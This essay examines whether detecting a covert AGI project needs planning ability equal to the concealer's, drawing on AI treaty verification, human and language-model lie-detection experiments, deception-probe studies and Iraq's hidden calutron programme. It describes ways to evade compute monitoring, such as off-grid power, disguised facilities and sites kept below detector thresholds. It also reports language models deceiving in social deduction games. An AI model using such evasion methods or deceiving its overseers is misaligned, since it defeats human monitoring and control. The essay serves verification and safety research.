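# Does detecting a covert AGI project require the strategic intelligence to run one?

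## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Some researchers and policy groups want states to agree not to build it, or not to build it yet, and a few have drafted a treaty. A state could cheat on any such treaty, and researchers who work on this problem study verification, the methods by which one party to an agreement can become justifiably confident that another is keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers from Oxford and elsewhere, points out that states may not be able to reach an agreement unless they can verify it.

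*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. The cap would be set in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the parties would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Suppose that the agreement has been in force for two years, and that one signatory left several thousand chips out of its declaration. The chips are now in a building disguised as a cold store, where a few dozen researchers continue the work their government promised to stop. For the agreement to stop them, someone would first have to detect the project.

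What goes on in the cold store is a covert AGI project: a deliberately hidden effort to build AGI in breach of a rule or agreement. The concealer is the party that runs the project and hides it. The detector is whoever or whatever looks for it, which could be an agency, an inspectorate, a piece of software or an AI system. The question is whether the detector must be as good at planning as the concealer. The ability at issue is strategic intelligence, meaning the ability to form long plans against an opponent who is also planning, and to foresee that opponent's plans. (Spy agencies use the same phrase for one of their products, which is a different thing.)

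Some writers have proposed a guardian AI, a system that would prevent others from building dangerous AI. If finding a covert project takes as much planning ability as hiding it, a guardian capable of the job is as dangerous as the AI it is meant to prevent. If sensors, bookkeeping, random visits and informants are enough, a much more limited system may do, or no AI at all. The question also matters for human inspectors, because a concealer may have its own AI plan the hiding. If detection requires equal ability, human inspectors would then fall permanently behind.

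No such treaty is in force, but preparations have begun. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP itself advises the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on a small group of engineers developing the necessary technology. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

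### What a covert project needs, and what it leaves behind

A covert AGI project first needs chips. AI computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale use of AI computing as use that involves thousands of chips for several months, so the concealer needs time as well as hardware. The chips also need electricity, about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That electricity turns into heat, which requires cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect a facility with 10,000 H100e to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a building far too small to need them for any ordinary purpose.

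A detector could also keep a list of the researchers who matter for frontier development. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts their number at only thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

Some of these needs are much easier to detect than others. Scher reports Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100e to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. Testing those ideas at scale does require a large cluster. The list of people may also stop being useful. Scher expects computing capacity to be the only necessary ingredient once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, and copies of a program are much harder to watch than a few thousand specialists.

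A signature is an observable trace that an activity leaves, such as heat, power draw, purchases or, in the nuclear case, isotopes in the air. A concealer can use denial or deception. Denial hides true signs from the detector. For instance, a state might run its site from its own reactor so that nothing shows on the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already deliver up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Deception supplies false signs. The cold store is a plausible deception because refrigerated buildings, like data centres, draw a flat load day and night and are expected to have chillers.

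Baker and colleagues distinguish between forbidden work in a data centre the detector doesn't know about and forbidden work in a declared one whose owner misreports what the chips are doing. Scher also distinguishes between possible culprits. A state project with good security may be wholly unknown to the authorities, while an established AI company is known to everybody and generally obeys the law. Rogue academics have few resources and would probably make slow progress, if any. The argument about strategic intelligence applies most strongly to a state, which can afford both the chips and the people to work out how to hide them.

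### What counts as detecting it

Detecting a project can mean suspecting that it exists, locating it, or proving to others what it is. Nuclear inspectors are used to separating these. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how inspectors searching for undeclared sites start with their own limited information and tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer, and only later follow up at a particular place. With AI, the gap between locating a project and proving what it is may be wider. The research group Epoch AI maps American data centres using satellite pictures and public sources. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group admits that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it may still not know who uses the machines.

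Timing matters as much as certainty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance. If the detector finds an undeclared run only after the developers have trained the model and copied it, the other side gets what Daley calls "information, not a warning". So the detector has to find the run during the months of training.

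How certain detection must be is partly a political matter. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. Each reflected a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept.

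Three rates make such doubt measurable. The hit rate is the share of violations that a detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are violations. A hit rate can depend sharply on the target. Koopmanschap and Barten give the example of a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

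*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the race between hiding and finding secret weapons programmes, and gives each of ten states a 0.5% chance per year of starting one. In 1,000 checks at that base rate, each covering one state for one year, about five would concern a real programme. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag four or five of those, along with about fifty innocent cases, so roughly eleven alarms in twelve would be false. This matters for the main question because even a very simple detector can reach a high hit rate by flagging nearly everything. The harder test is whether it can also keep false alarms to a rate inspectors can handle, which a concealer can try to prevent by imitating an ordinary business.

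### The argument in three premises

The case for thinking that the detector must match the concealer goes like this:

1. A capable concealer chooses its concealment in the light of how the detector works.
2. Recognising concealment chosen in this way requires anticipating it.
3. Anticipating it requires planning ability at least equal to the concealer's.

Therefore the detector needs the intelligence to run such a project.

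The conclusion concerns only the planning ability a detector needs. Running a covert project also takes chips, money and skill in machine learning, which a detector could lack. How well the detector must plan depends on who is hiding the project. A competent human agency would meet the requirement against a human-run ministry. The requirement becomes alarming when the concealer has an AI that plans better than people do.

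Arms control offers support for the claim that concealers plan around the detector. Seismographs can detect underground nuclear tests, but Daley describes a known way to weaken the seismic signal, called cavity decoupling. The tester sets off the device inside a large underground cavity. An AI project could do something similar. Anyone who has read that Clymer's program misses sites under 10 megawatts knows to build below that size. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook for intelligence analysts, says that some adversaries, including non-state groups, can adapt faster than the people who monitor them.

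But knowing how a detector works does not always help the evader. The building still has to release its heat somewhere. Hiding a nuclear test by cavity decoupling rested on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and what other signatures the attempt would produce. The evader also cannot guarantee that none of its own engineers will talk.

Recognising concealment may require anticipating it, because good concealment leaves nothing to react to. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a US government text, tells analysts to keep the hypothesis of denial and deception on their list even when they have no evidence for it, since they should not expect to see any until they have carefully analysed that possibility. On this view, a detector that cannot think of the deception will never find the evidence for it. A detector with the wrong idea of the deception does little better. If it assumes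 that an opponent will choose as it would, an error analysts call mirror-imaging, it will look hard in the wrong place.

Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from a learned or calculated normal pattern, without a theory of who caused the departure or why. It therefore seems not to require strategic intelligence, but a concealer who knows the normal pattern can try to shape its traces to fit.

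This works only if the concealer can shape the traces without sacrificing too much. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a statistical test on the electricity that a data centre draws. The test is "anytime-valid", so the detector can check the result as often as it likes without accumulating false alarms. When somebody tries to defeat the test during a long training run, it catches most such runs within a day. Bookkeeping can also reveal a hidden project. If a factory has shipped 20,000 chips and inspectors can account for only 18,000, they know that 2,000 are missing without having to guess where the chips went or how they were diverted. Informants can report a scheme that no outsider had thought of, and Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. But somebody still had to choose to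 measure power and consider how an operator might try to defeat the measurement, so the foresight may have moved into the design of the test rather than disappeared.

The premise with the most theory behind it is that anticipating a planner takes at least equal planning ability. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves.

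Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* models the contest as a game between an evader and a predictor. In each round, the evader chooses 0 or 1 and the predictor guesses which, each having seen the other's earlier choices. The predictor wins the round if the guess is correct. Hibbard proved that for any computable, increasing function *f*, there is a single predictor that works against every evader that computes its first *n* choices in fewer than *f(n)* steps for all large enough *n*. Against each of these evaders, the predictor guesses correctly in every round from some round onwards.

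The predictor works by brute force. It runs all evader programs up to a length that grows with each round, discards those whose output doesn't match what the real evader has done so far, and predicts the next output of the first program left on the list. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the predictor's output turns it into an evader that escapes every predictor working within the limit. The side with enough extra computing power to simulate all its possible opponents therefore wins, and Hibbard calls the game an arms race in computing resources.

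Nobody could actually play the game that way. Hibbard says the universal predictor on which this one is modelled would need too much computing time to run in our universe. He also tried the game with modest programs that learn from lookup tables. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost, and over a broad range of settings one player ended up with all the resources. This is some evidence that the arms race exists at ordinary scales too, though the players were very simple.

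Both sources also contain a reply to this argument. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win, and Arbital's entry says that people can often predict the consequences of a superior planner's actions better than the actions themselves. Someone trying to detect a project may be unable to guess its cover story but can still be confident that it will need chips and power. The entry adds that even the actions can be predictable in a domain so simple and closed that the best play is already known, because superior intelligence gives no advantage there.

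Hibbard's reply is to choose at random. A player who picks 0 or 1 with equal probability wins half the rounds whatever the opponent does, and in the software trials, more frequent random choices kept either player from taking everything. The choices must be truly random, because an opponent with enough computing power can learn to predict the pseudo-random sequences that ordinary programs generate from a formula. The player wins as often as half the time only because there are two options. An inspector who picks one of a hundred sites at random has only a 1% chance of finding the right one, but the concealer cannot lower that chance by choosing the site cleverly.

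### Three readings of "requires"

The word "requires" has not been defined so far. It could mean that it is logically impossible for a detector with less planning ability than the concealer to succeed. A single success would refute that, and one is easy to imagine. For example, an accountant could take the project's invoices to a foreign embassy. Few people would defend the claim in this form, although the Deep Blue argument can leave the impression that it has been proved.

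A more serious, practical reading is that a detector without strategic intelligence would fail too often against the best concealers for anyone to rely on it. This is a claim about hit rates, so evidence can bear on it, but the historical record contains only the secret programmes that somebody eventually found. Nobody can count the programmes that were never found as misses.

Or the claim could be that strategic intelligence has to be present somewhere in the whole system, perhaps only among its designers. The sensors may be simple and the rules for reading them mechanical, but people chose both with an opponent in mind. This would be good news for a guardian AI, because the designers could do the planning while the machine in the field only measured and compared. But the concealer can take its time studying a finished detector before responding to it. The technology also changes. Daley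 points out that better algorithms could let a training run stay under an agreed computing limit and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Designers would have to keep revising their work, and it isn't obvious that they could do so fast enough against a concealer with a very capable AI.

### Three questions to put to each case

Evidence on all this comes from quite different places, among them experiments on lying, the history of secret weapons programmes, the theory of inspection and the monitoring of data centres. The same three questions make the cases comparable:

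1. Did the project leave traces that it could not remove?
2. Did reading those traces take a model of the opponent's plan?
3. Could the detector's designers have supplied that model beforehand?

A case of concealment counts against the argument if traces remained and a detector could read them without a model of the opponent's plan. If the detector needed such a model, but its designers could have written it down in advance, the case supports only the claim that the system needs strategic intelligence somewhere. A case supports the full argument if the concealer removed or faked every trace that mattered, or if the detector had to work out, while the project was running, a plan that nobody had foreseen.

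## Are good liars better at catching lies? Experiments on people and language models

The premise that anticipating a planner takes at least equal planning ability is hard to test on states, because nobody can rerun a secret programme with a more capable inspector. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested a similar idea on a small scale. They measure how well participants lie and how well they detect lies, then check whether the best liars are also the best detectors. A single ability behind both skills would give the premise some support. If the skills are separate, someone might be able to build a detector that catches deception well without being good at deceiving.

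### A lying game with prizes

*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reviews an experiment the three had published the year before, the Deceptive Interaction Task. Fifty-one adults sat in circles with strangers, in nine groups of five and one of six. Each first filled in a survey of ten opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places, so the experimenters knew what everybody really thought. On each turn, one person received a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then spoke for about 20 seconds. The others marked the statement as truth or lie. Roles changed at random from turn to turn, so everyone both spoke and judged. The experimenters offered £50 each to the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge.

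The experimenters scored both jobs with signal detection theory, which separates skill from bias. Suppose a judge hears 20 lies and 20 truths and calls 16 of the lies lies. A hit rate of 80% looks impressive until one learns that the same judge also called 16 of the truths lies. A second judge, who flags 12 of the lies and 8 of the truths, catches fewer lies but can tell them from truths to some extent. The measure of skill is

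*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The first judge scores 0. For the second, *z*(0.6) is about 0.25 and *z*(0.4) about −0.25, so the score is 0.5. Speakers get a *d′* too, worked out from the verdicts of everyone who judged them. A good liar has a low one, because listeners can't tell that person's lies from their truths.

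The average judge scored 0.24, which for a judge with no bias toward either answer means catching about 55 of every 100 lies and mistaking about 45 of every 100 truths for lies. Better liars tended to be better judges. The correlation between a person's speaker score and judge score was −0.35, which is negative because a low speaker score marks a good liar. The link is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation between people, and with only 51 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.57.

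Neither skill showed a link with IQ, empathy or how well people said they could identify their own emotions. Wright and colleagues tentatively suggest that both skills come from practice and from paying attention to other people. If so, the ability they measured isn't the general reasoning that lets somebody plan a secret programme, and the correlation supports the premise less than it seems to. But only 31 participants took the IQ test, too few to rule out a moderate link.

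Two earlier studies without live interaction, by DePaulo and Rosenthal and by Manstead, Wagner and MacDonald, had found no relationship between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) replicated the live experiment with 75 new people and found a stronger correlation, −0.47. The replication came from the same laboratory as the original.

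The judges in the repeat were right only 51.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Timing the speakers might have worked better. On average, people took 4.1 seconds to start speaking when they were telling the truth and 5.5 when they were lying, and they spoke for about 22 seconds when truthful and 17 when lying. Nobody tried to classify individual statements this way, and their times would vary more than the averages do. Liars can also reduce the delay. The speakers whose lies were hardest to spot showed a smaller difference in delay between lying and telling the truth.

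### The liar matters more than the judge

People are generally poor at detecting lies. Wright and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of nearly 24,500 judgements, in which people were right about 54% of the time. They accepted roughly 65% of truths but caught only 40% of lies. Another meta-analysis examined 158 possible cues to lying and found that some, such as a change in vocal pitch, were real but so weak and variable that they were almost useless to a judge.

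Liars vary much more than judges do. Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, report Bond and DePaulo's reliability coefficients, which run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly repeatable measurement. The coefficient was 0.58 for differences in how detectable speakers are, but only 0.30 for differences in how credulous judges are. Verigin and colleagues also cite a study in which the speaker's demeanour explained up to 98% of the variance in accuracy. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports the same imbalance. Its 117 judges watched video clips of ten speakers and averaged 55.7% accuracy. The clips gave a reliable measure of how detectable each speaker was but could not reliably rank the judges.

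These findings are hard to reconcile with the strong correlation in the Deceptive Interaction Task, because a score that is mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. Either live conversation brings out differences between judges that video hides, or luck inflated the correlation. The findings also raise a problem for the premise, because if the outcome depends mainly on the liar, making the judge as skilled as the liar helps little, and a really good liar will fool almost everybody.

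All these experiments, however, exclude the evidence people usually use to discover lies. *How People Really Detect Lies* (Park and colleagues, 2002) asked people to recall a lie they had discovered and how they found out. Most had learned of it from third parties or physical evidence, and few had relied on how the liar spoke or behaved. Levine, who worked on that study, later developed truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something triggers suspicion. When a participant gives strangers a false opinion about smoking because a card says to, the strangers have no receipts or witnesses to check. The laboratory therefore tests the premise where it is most plausible, when the only evidence is how the liar speaks and behaves. Outside the laboratory, a betrayed spouse who finds a hotel bill doesn't have to be better at scheming than the liar, and neither does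 an inspectorate with an informant.

A judge can also prepare for a liar's strategy. Verigin and colleagues surveyed 194 people, and those who rated themselves good liars said they embed the lie in true information, keep it simple and make it plausible. Liars also tend to supply details that nobody can check, and researchers have built an interviewing technique, the Verifiability Approach, around that tendency. Because its designers have already worked out the liar's strategy, an interviewer who could never have done so can still apply the technique, at least until liars learn about it.

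### Language models on both sides

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can play liar and judge in far more games than human volunteers could. Researchers mostly have them play social deduction games, in which a minority tries to stay hidden while the majority tries to identify it and vote it out.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 810 text-only games of the video game Among Us with 11 models. Five crewmates try to finish tasks around a ship while two impostors pretend to work and kill them. When somebody reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The models received the rules but no suggestions about how to deceive. Each got two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for its results as an impostor and one for its results as a crewmate. An impostor rated *R*ᵢ that faces crewmates with an average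 rating of *R*c has an expected chance of winning of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*c − *R*ᵢ)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins in eleven. After each game the impostor's rating moves by 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and *E*.

Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, earned much higher ratings for deception than the rest, but were only about as good as smaller models at detection. In a further 400 games, Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor while Phi-4, a much smaller model, did better as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso covered 18 models in the version they published later in 2025, and found that those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) are comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting. This looks like bad news for detectors, since making a model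 more capable would improve its ability to deceive more than its ability to detect deception.

The ratings are based on wins, though, and an impostor can win without fooling anybody, such as by surviving until time runs out. So in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) questioned the players during meetings about what they believed. Over more than 8,700 games with 21 models, crewmate ratings correlated strongly with measured detection skill (0.81), but impostor ratings correlated only weakly with measured deception skill (0.22). Among open-weight models, detection improved with size and deception did not, the reverse of what the win-based ratings had suggested. This result deserves more weight because Mirakhor measured deception directly.

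Mirakhor also found that the models best at identifying impostors tended to do worst as impostors themselves, a correlation of −0.62. The set-up could produce much of this correlation by itself, because each model played against copies of itself, and an impostor has a harder time when its crewmates are good at identifying impostors. The result therefore may not contradict the finding that good human liars are good judges.

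*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scored individual statements as well as wins in games of Werewolf, with two werewolves hidden among eight players. The other players included a seer, who could inspect one player's role each night, and a doctor, who could protect one player from the werewolves. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. The paper reports that these judgments were 52% accurate.

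However, its figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 7,320 statements and says that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. The results section gives 324 statements, 69.4% of which the speakers themselves, including those in honest roles, labelled deceptive. The counts of right and wrong verdicts in that section give an accuracy of about 57%. By the same counts, a player who called every statement deceptive would have been right about 72% of the time. Scored as in the human experiment, the verdicts have a *d′* of about 0.33, not far from the human judges' 0.24. Players were also slightly more likely to flag the seer's statements as deceptive than the werewolves', apparently because seers hold back what they know. The paper is weak evidence because it doesn't name the model it tested, but its results fit the pattern that human judges do badly when they have only words to go on.

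Lies are somewhat easier to detect when there is more text to read. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, and asked it to name the two mafia members. In games between copies of GPT-4o, a newer model, it got at least one right in 52% of transcripts, compared with about 38% for guessing. In games between people, it did so in 59%, compared with about 40% for guessing. Its success rate on the GPT-4o games rose from 31% on the first day of play to 69% on the third.

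More thinking helps the liar too. In Avalon, another game of this kind, players go on missions that hidden saboteurs can make fail. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play it at several levels of reasoning effort. To earn trust, the saboteurs let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. The numbers are small, but this tactic is the closest these games come to strategic intelligence, because the saboteur gives up an early win to make a later move harder to foresee.

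### Reading the liar's activations

When the liar is a language model, a detector can examine the model's internal computations instead of the conversation. A language model produces text by computing lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on these activations. Each probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of deception. They trained one probe on Phi-4's activations from factual questions paired with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then applied it to games of Among Us, which were not in its training data.

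Golechha and Garriga-Alonso measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive statement scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%. In the published version, they report that probes trained this way consistently exceed 95%, even without seeing the model's written reasoning. The preprint's text and graphs give different values for what seem to be the same probes, though all are above 85%. The measure does not show how many false alarms a probe would raise where deception is rare.

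This weighted sum detected deception by a vastly more capable model, though it can't plan or foresee another's plan. This result is the clearest evidence in these experiments against the premise. The lying model left a trace that it did not remove, and reading the trace did not require a model of the liar's plan. The designers supplied all the necessary foresight when they chose the training examples.

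Such a probe may recognise the state of being an impostor rather than lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sorts statements from games between seven models by the speaker's role and by whether the statement is false. Crewmates lie so rarely that the researchers had to generate all 1,616 false crewmate statements by having the same model replay the situation with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. The paper finds that probes detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model never puts into words.

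A larger doubt is whether the probe would still work if the liar knew about it. The models playing Among Us had no reason to disguise their activations and no chance to practise doing so. Probes also work only on models, so they can't be used on a foreign minister. A covert project might well use an AI to plan its concealment, but anyone with access to that AI's activations would already have found the project.

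### Cues in the language or a theory of the liar's mind

A detector that has only the liar's words can look for speech habits that suggest lying or try to work out what the liar wants others to believe. Two papers from November 2026 each take one of these approaches.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang et al., 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than ordinary villagers, but the differences were less than 0.1 dictionary matches per hundred words. Wolves also seemed more emotional, but that difference vanished when the researchers removed the word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence") from their dictionary. Five language models then tried to tell wolves from villagers using single statements, after seeing two labelled examples of each. Their accuracy ranged from 60.8%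 to 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. From worst to best, they were GPT-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and GLM.

That is better than people do with human lies, but Cui and colleagues stress that they did not check whether any statement was false. Wolves, unlike villagers, know who their teammates are, and that alone could make them talk differently. A conventional text classifier separated the wolves' side from the good side with 85.7% accuracy. It was more accurate, at 89.8%, when separating the good side's villagers from its seer and other special roles, so it had apparently learned how players in different roles talk.

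Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained a detector to reason about others' beliefs and aims. They generated 250 games of Avalon in which one honest player, the Investigator, must identify two saboteurs among four others. For each round, the training data included the case for and against each player, a level of suspicion and what that player seemed to believe. For strong suspects, the data also included what the player wanted the Investigator to believe. The best detector, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B, also learned to label each statement with one of 37 tactics, such as half-truths or reverse accusations.

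On 25 games held out from training, the trained small model named exactly the right pair in 18. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model, also got 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 12. The same small model without the training got 12, and guessing would get about 4. GPT-5.2 had written most of the players' lines, so the small model was detecting lies written by a much more capable one.

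Of the two approaches, training on the liar's mind seems to help more, although the two papers' scores are not directly comparable. But the gain depended on who was lying. Saad and colleagues also tested their detectors on 20 games between people. The detector that had solved 18 of the 25 generated games named the right pair in 7 of these, while its untrained version did so in 4. With a different prompt, the untrained model got 8, and in three of the four set-ups the detectors trained for that prompt did no better on average, or did worse. Training did improve the detectors' round-by-round suspicions throughout.

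The likely reason is that the generated liars drew their tactics from the same list of 37 that the detector had studied. The designers had supplied a model of the opponent, which worked well against liars who kept to the list, but people did not keep to it. Reasoning about minds also may not have produced the gain, because none of the eight training runs taught the model to name the saboteurs without such reasoning. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) points out that a player can win the usual game just by tracking who looks suspicious, so it adds a third faction that, unlike everyone else, benefits from looking suspicious. A player must then also work out whose deception to act on.

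### What carries over to states

In all these games the players know that somebody is lying, and they usually know how many liars there are. An Investigator in Avalon who picks a pair at random is right one time in six. An inspectorate checking a country for a covert AGI project does not know whether there is anything to find, and in most years there probably isn't. Judges who wrongly flag over 40% of honest statements, as both the people and the Werewolf players did, would be useless at such a low base rate, because nearly all their accusations would be false.

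However, a liar in these games has an easier task than a state would, since a player's lie consists only of words. The builders of the disguised cold store would have to keep their story consistent with its power supply, its cooling and the missing chips. Avalon players face a limited version of this constraint. If a mission with two members fails and the Investigator was one of them, the other must be the saboteur, whatever that player says. Applying this rule only requires keeping track of who went on each mission. The rule applied in 85 of the 250 games that Saad and colleagues generated, and the Investigator's recorded reasoning ended with the right pair in 84 of them. In the other 165 games, it did so in 149 (90%).

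A state also differs from a player because it consists of many people. If the success of a lie depends mainly on the liar's skill, a project with several dozen researchers is vulnerable, because some of them will lie badly. An inspector who could question them all separately would have better odds than a judge who faces one practised speaker, and wouldn't need to be cleverer than the person who wrote the cover story. The concealer's obvious response is to choose which researchers the inspector meets. The usefulness of interviews therefore depends on whether the agreement lets inspectors choose whom they question, and its drafters can settle that before anyone starts to cheat.

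## Iraq: a nuclear programme missed before 1991 and weapons imagined in 2003

Unlike players in a laboratory game, the analysts who watched Iraq had to decide whether there was anything to find. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they missed a uranium enrichment programme that had reached industrial scale. In 2002, most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, which it had ended in 1991. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq throughout, so the same opponent fooled them both times.

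*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two former inspectors in Iraq, puts the missed programme's workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry, reported in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) that American agencies had detected no coordinated weapons programme by November 1990 and expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s. Hawkins, a division leader at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *Déjà Vu All Over Again* (1993) a consensus from earlier in 1990 that Iraq was several months to a year from a weapon. He attributes the accuracy of that estimate to "good fortune", because the people who made it had no idea of the programme's size.

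### A method that experts had written off

A bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. A calutron does this with a magnet. It vaporises a uranium compound, gives the uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a vacuum across a magnetic field, which bends their paths into arcs. An atom of mass *m* and charge *q*, accelerated by a voltage *V* through a field of strength *B*, follows an arc of radius

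*r* = √(2*mV*/*q*) / *B*.

Heavier atoms therefore follow a wider curve. The masses differ by 1.3% and the radii by about 0.6%, so after a half-circle with a radius of one metre, the two beams land about 13 millimetres apart, and separate collectors can catch them.

This works, but very slowly. Iraq designed its production machines around 150-milliamp beams, each of which carries about 32 grams of uranium a day, including less than a quarter of a gram of uranium-235. Even if one beam ran without a break and the collector caught every atom, it would take about 180 years to gather 15 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb. A useful plant therefore needs many beams, huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

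The United States ran calutrons at its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. Jasny's *John M. Googin* recounts that it shut the process down after the war in favour of gaseous diffusion. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts discounted Iraqi calutrons because the machines had proved slow and inefficient in the 1940s.

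The analysts were mirror-imaging when they judged calutrons by what had suited the United States, because Iraq's circumstances were different. Iraq had cheap hydroelectric capacity that lay idle much of the time. Any research laboratory could buy the components without an export licence, and unclassified data from the wartime American programme gave Iraqi engineers a starting point. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) points out that no enrichment method was described more fully in the scientific literature than this one. Iraqi officials also told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the supplies would attract attention.

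Mirror-imaging explains only part of the failure. Analysts also did not allow for how much modern electronics could improve an old machine, although their doubts about its performance had some basis. When the war began, Iraq's main plant had 8 of its planned 70 separators running. Davis and Kay describe one separator that was available 15–25% of the time, against a design target of 55%, and they do not know whether Iraq could have made the full plant work. They also mention that American policy had tilted towards Iraq during its war with Iran, which may have made concealment easier.

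Throughout, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had been visiting the Tuwaitha research site, where Iraq built its prototype calutrons. But their routine inspections covered only nuclear material that Iraq had declared, so they checked just the reactors.

Iraq did take care to disguise its purchases. Each large separator needed iron magnet parts about 4.5 metres across. The Iraqi State Electric Establishment ordered them from a European foundry in a crude shape that would arouse no suspicion, and Iraqi plants machined them to final form. The purpose of any one such order would be hard to recognise. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of ordinary components should have raised questions anyway.

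Analysts failed to anticipate Iraq's calutrons, though doing so would have taken only modest foresight. A list of every process that had enriched uranium for a bomb would have included them, and analysts could have drawn it up decades earlier without knowing anything about Saddam. In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), the physicist Gsponer says he had concluded as early as 1979 that Iraq would use them. This is his own account, written long afterwards, and Iraqi officials dated their work on the method from 1982.

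### How the programme came to light

The first clue came by chance during the war. American planners thought Tarmiya, a large site on the Tigris north of Baghdad, might be a missile factory or a plant for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. A plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out. Analysts could tell that Iraq valued the equipment without knowing what it was, and air raids soon destroyed both Tarmiya and an identical site at Ash Sharqat.

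The ceasefire required Iraq to declare its banned weapons and admit inspectors. When the first team inspected Tarmiya in May 1991, it could rule out missiles and centrifuges. One hall measured about 80 by 120 metres, and the buildings beside it held 132 transformers of one megawatt each. Few industrial processes need so much power in one hall, and the layout fitted calutrons.

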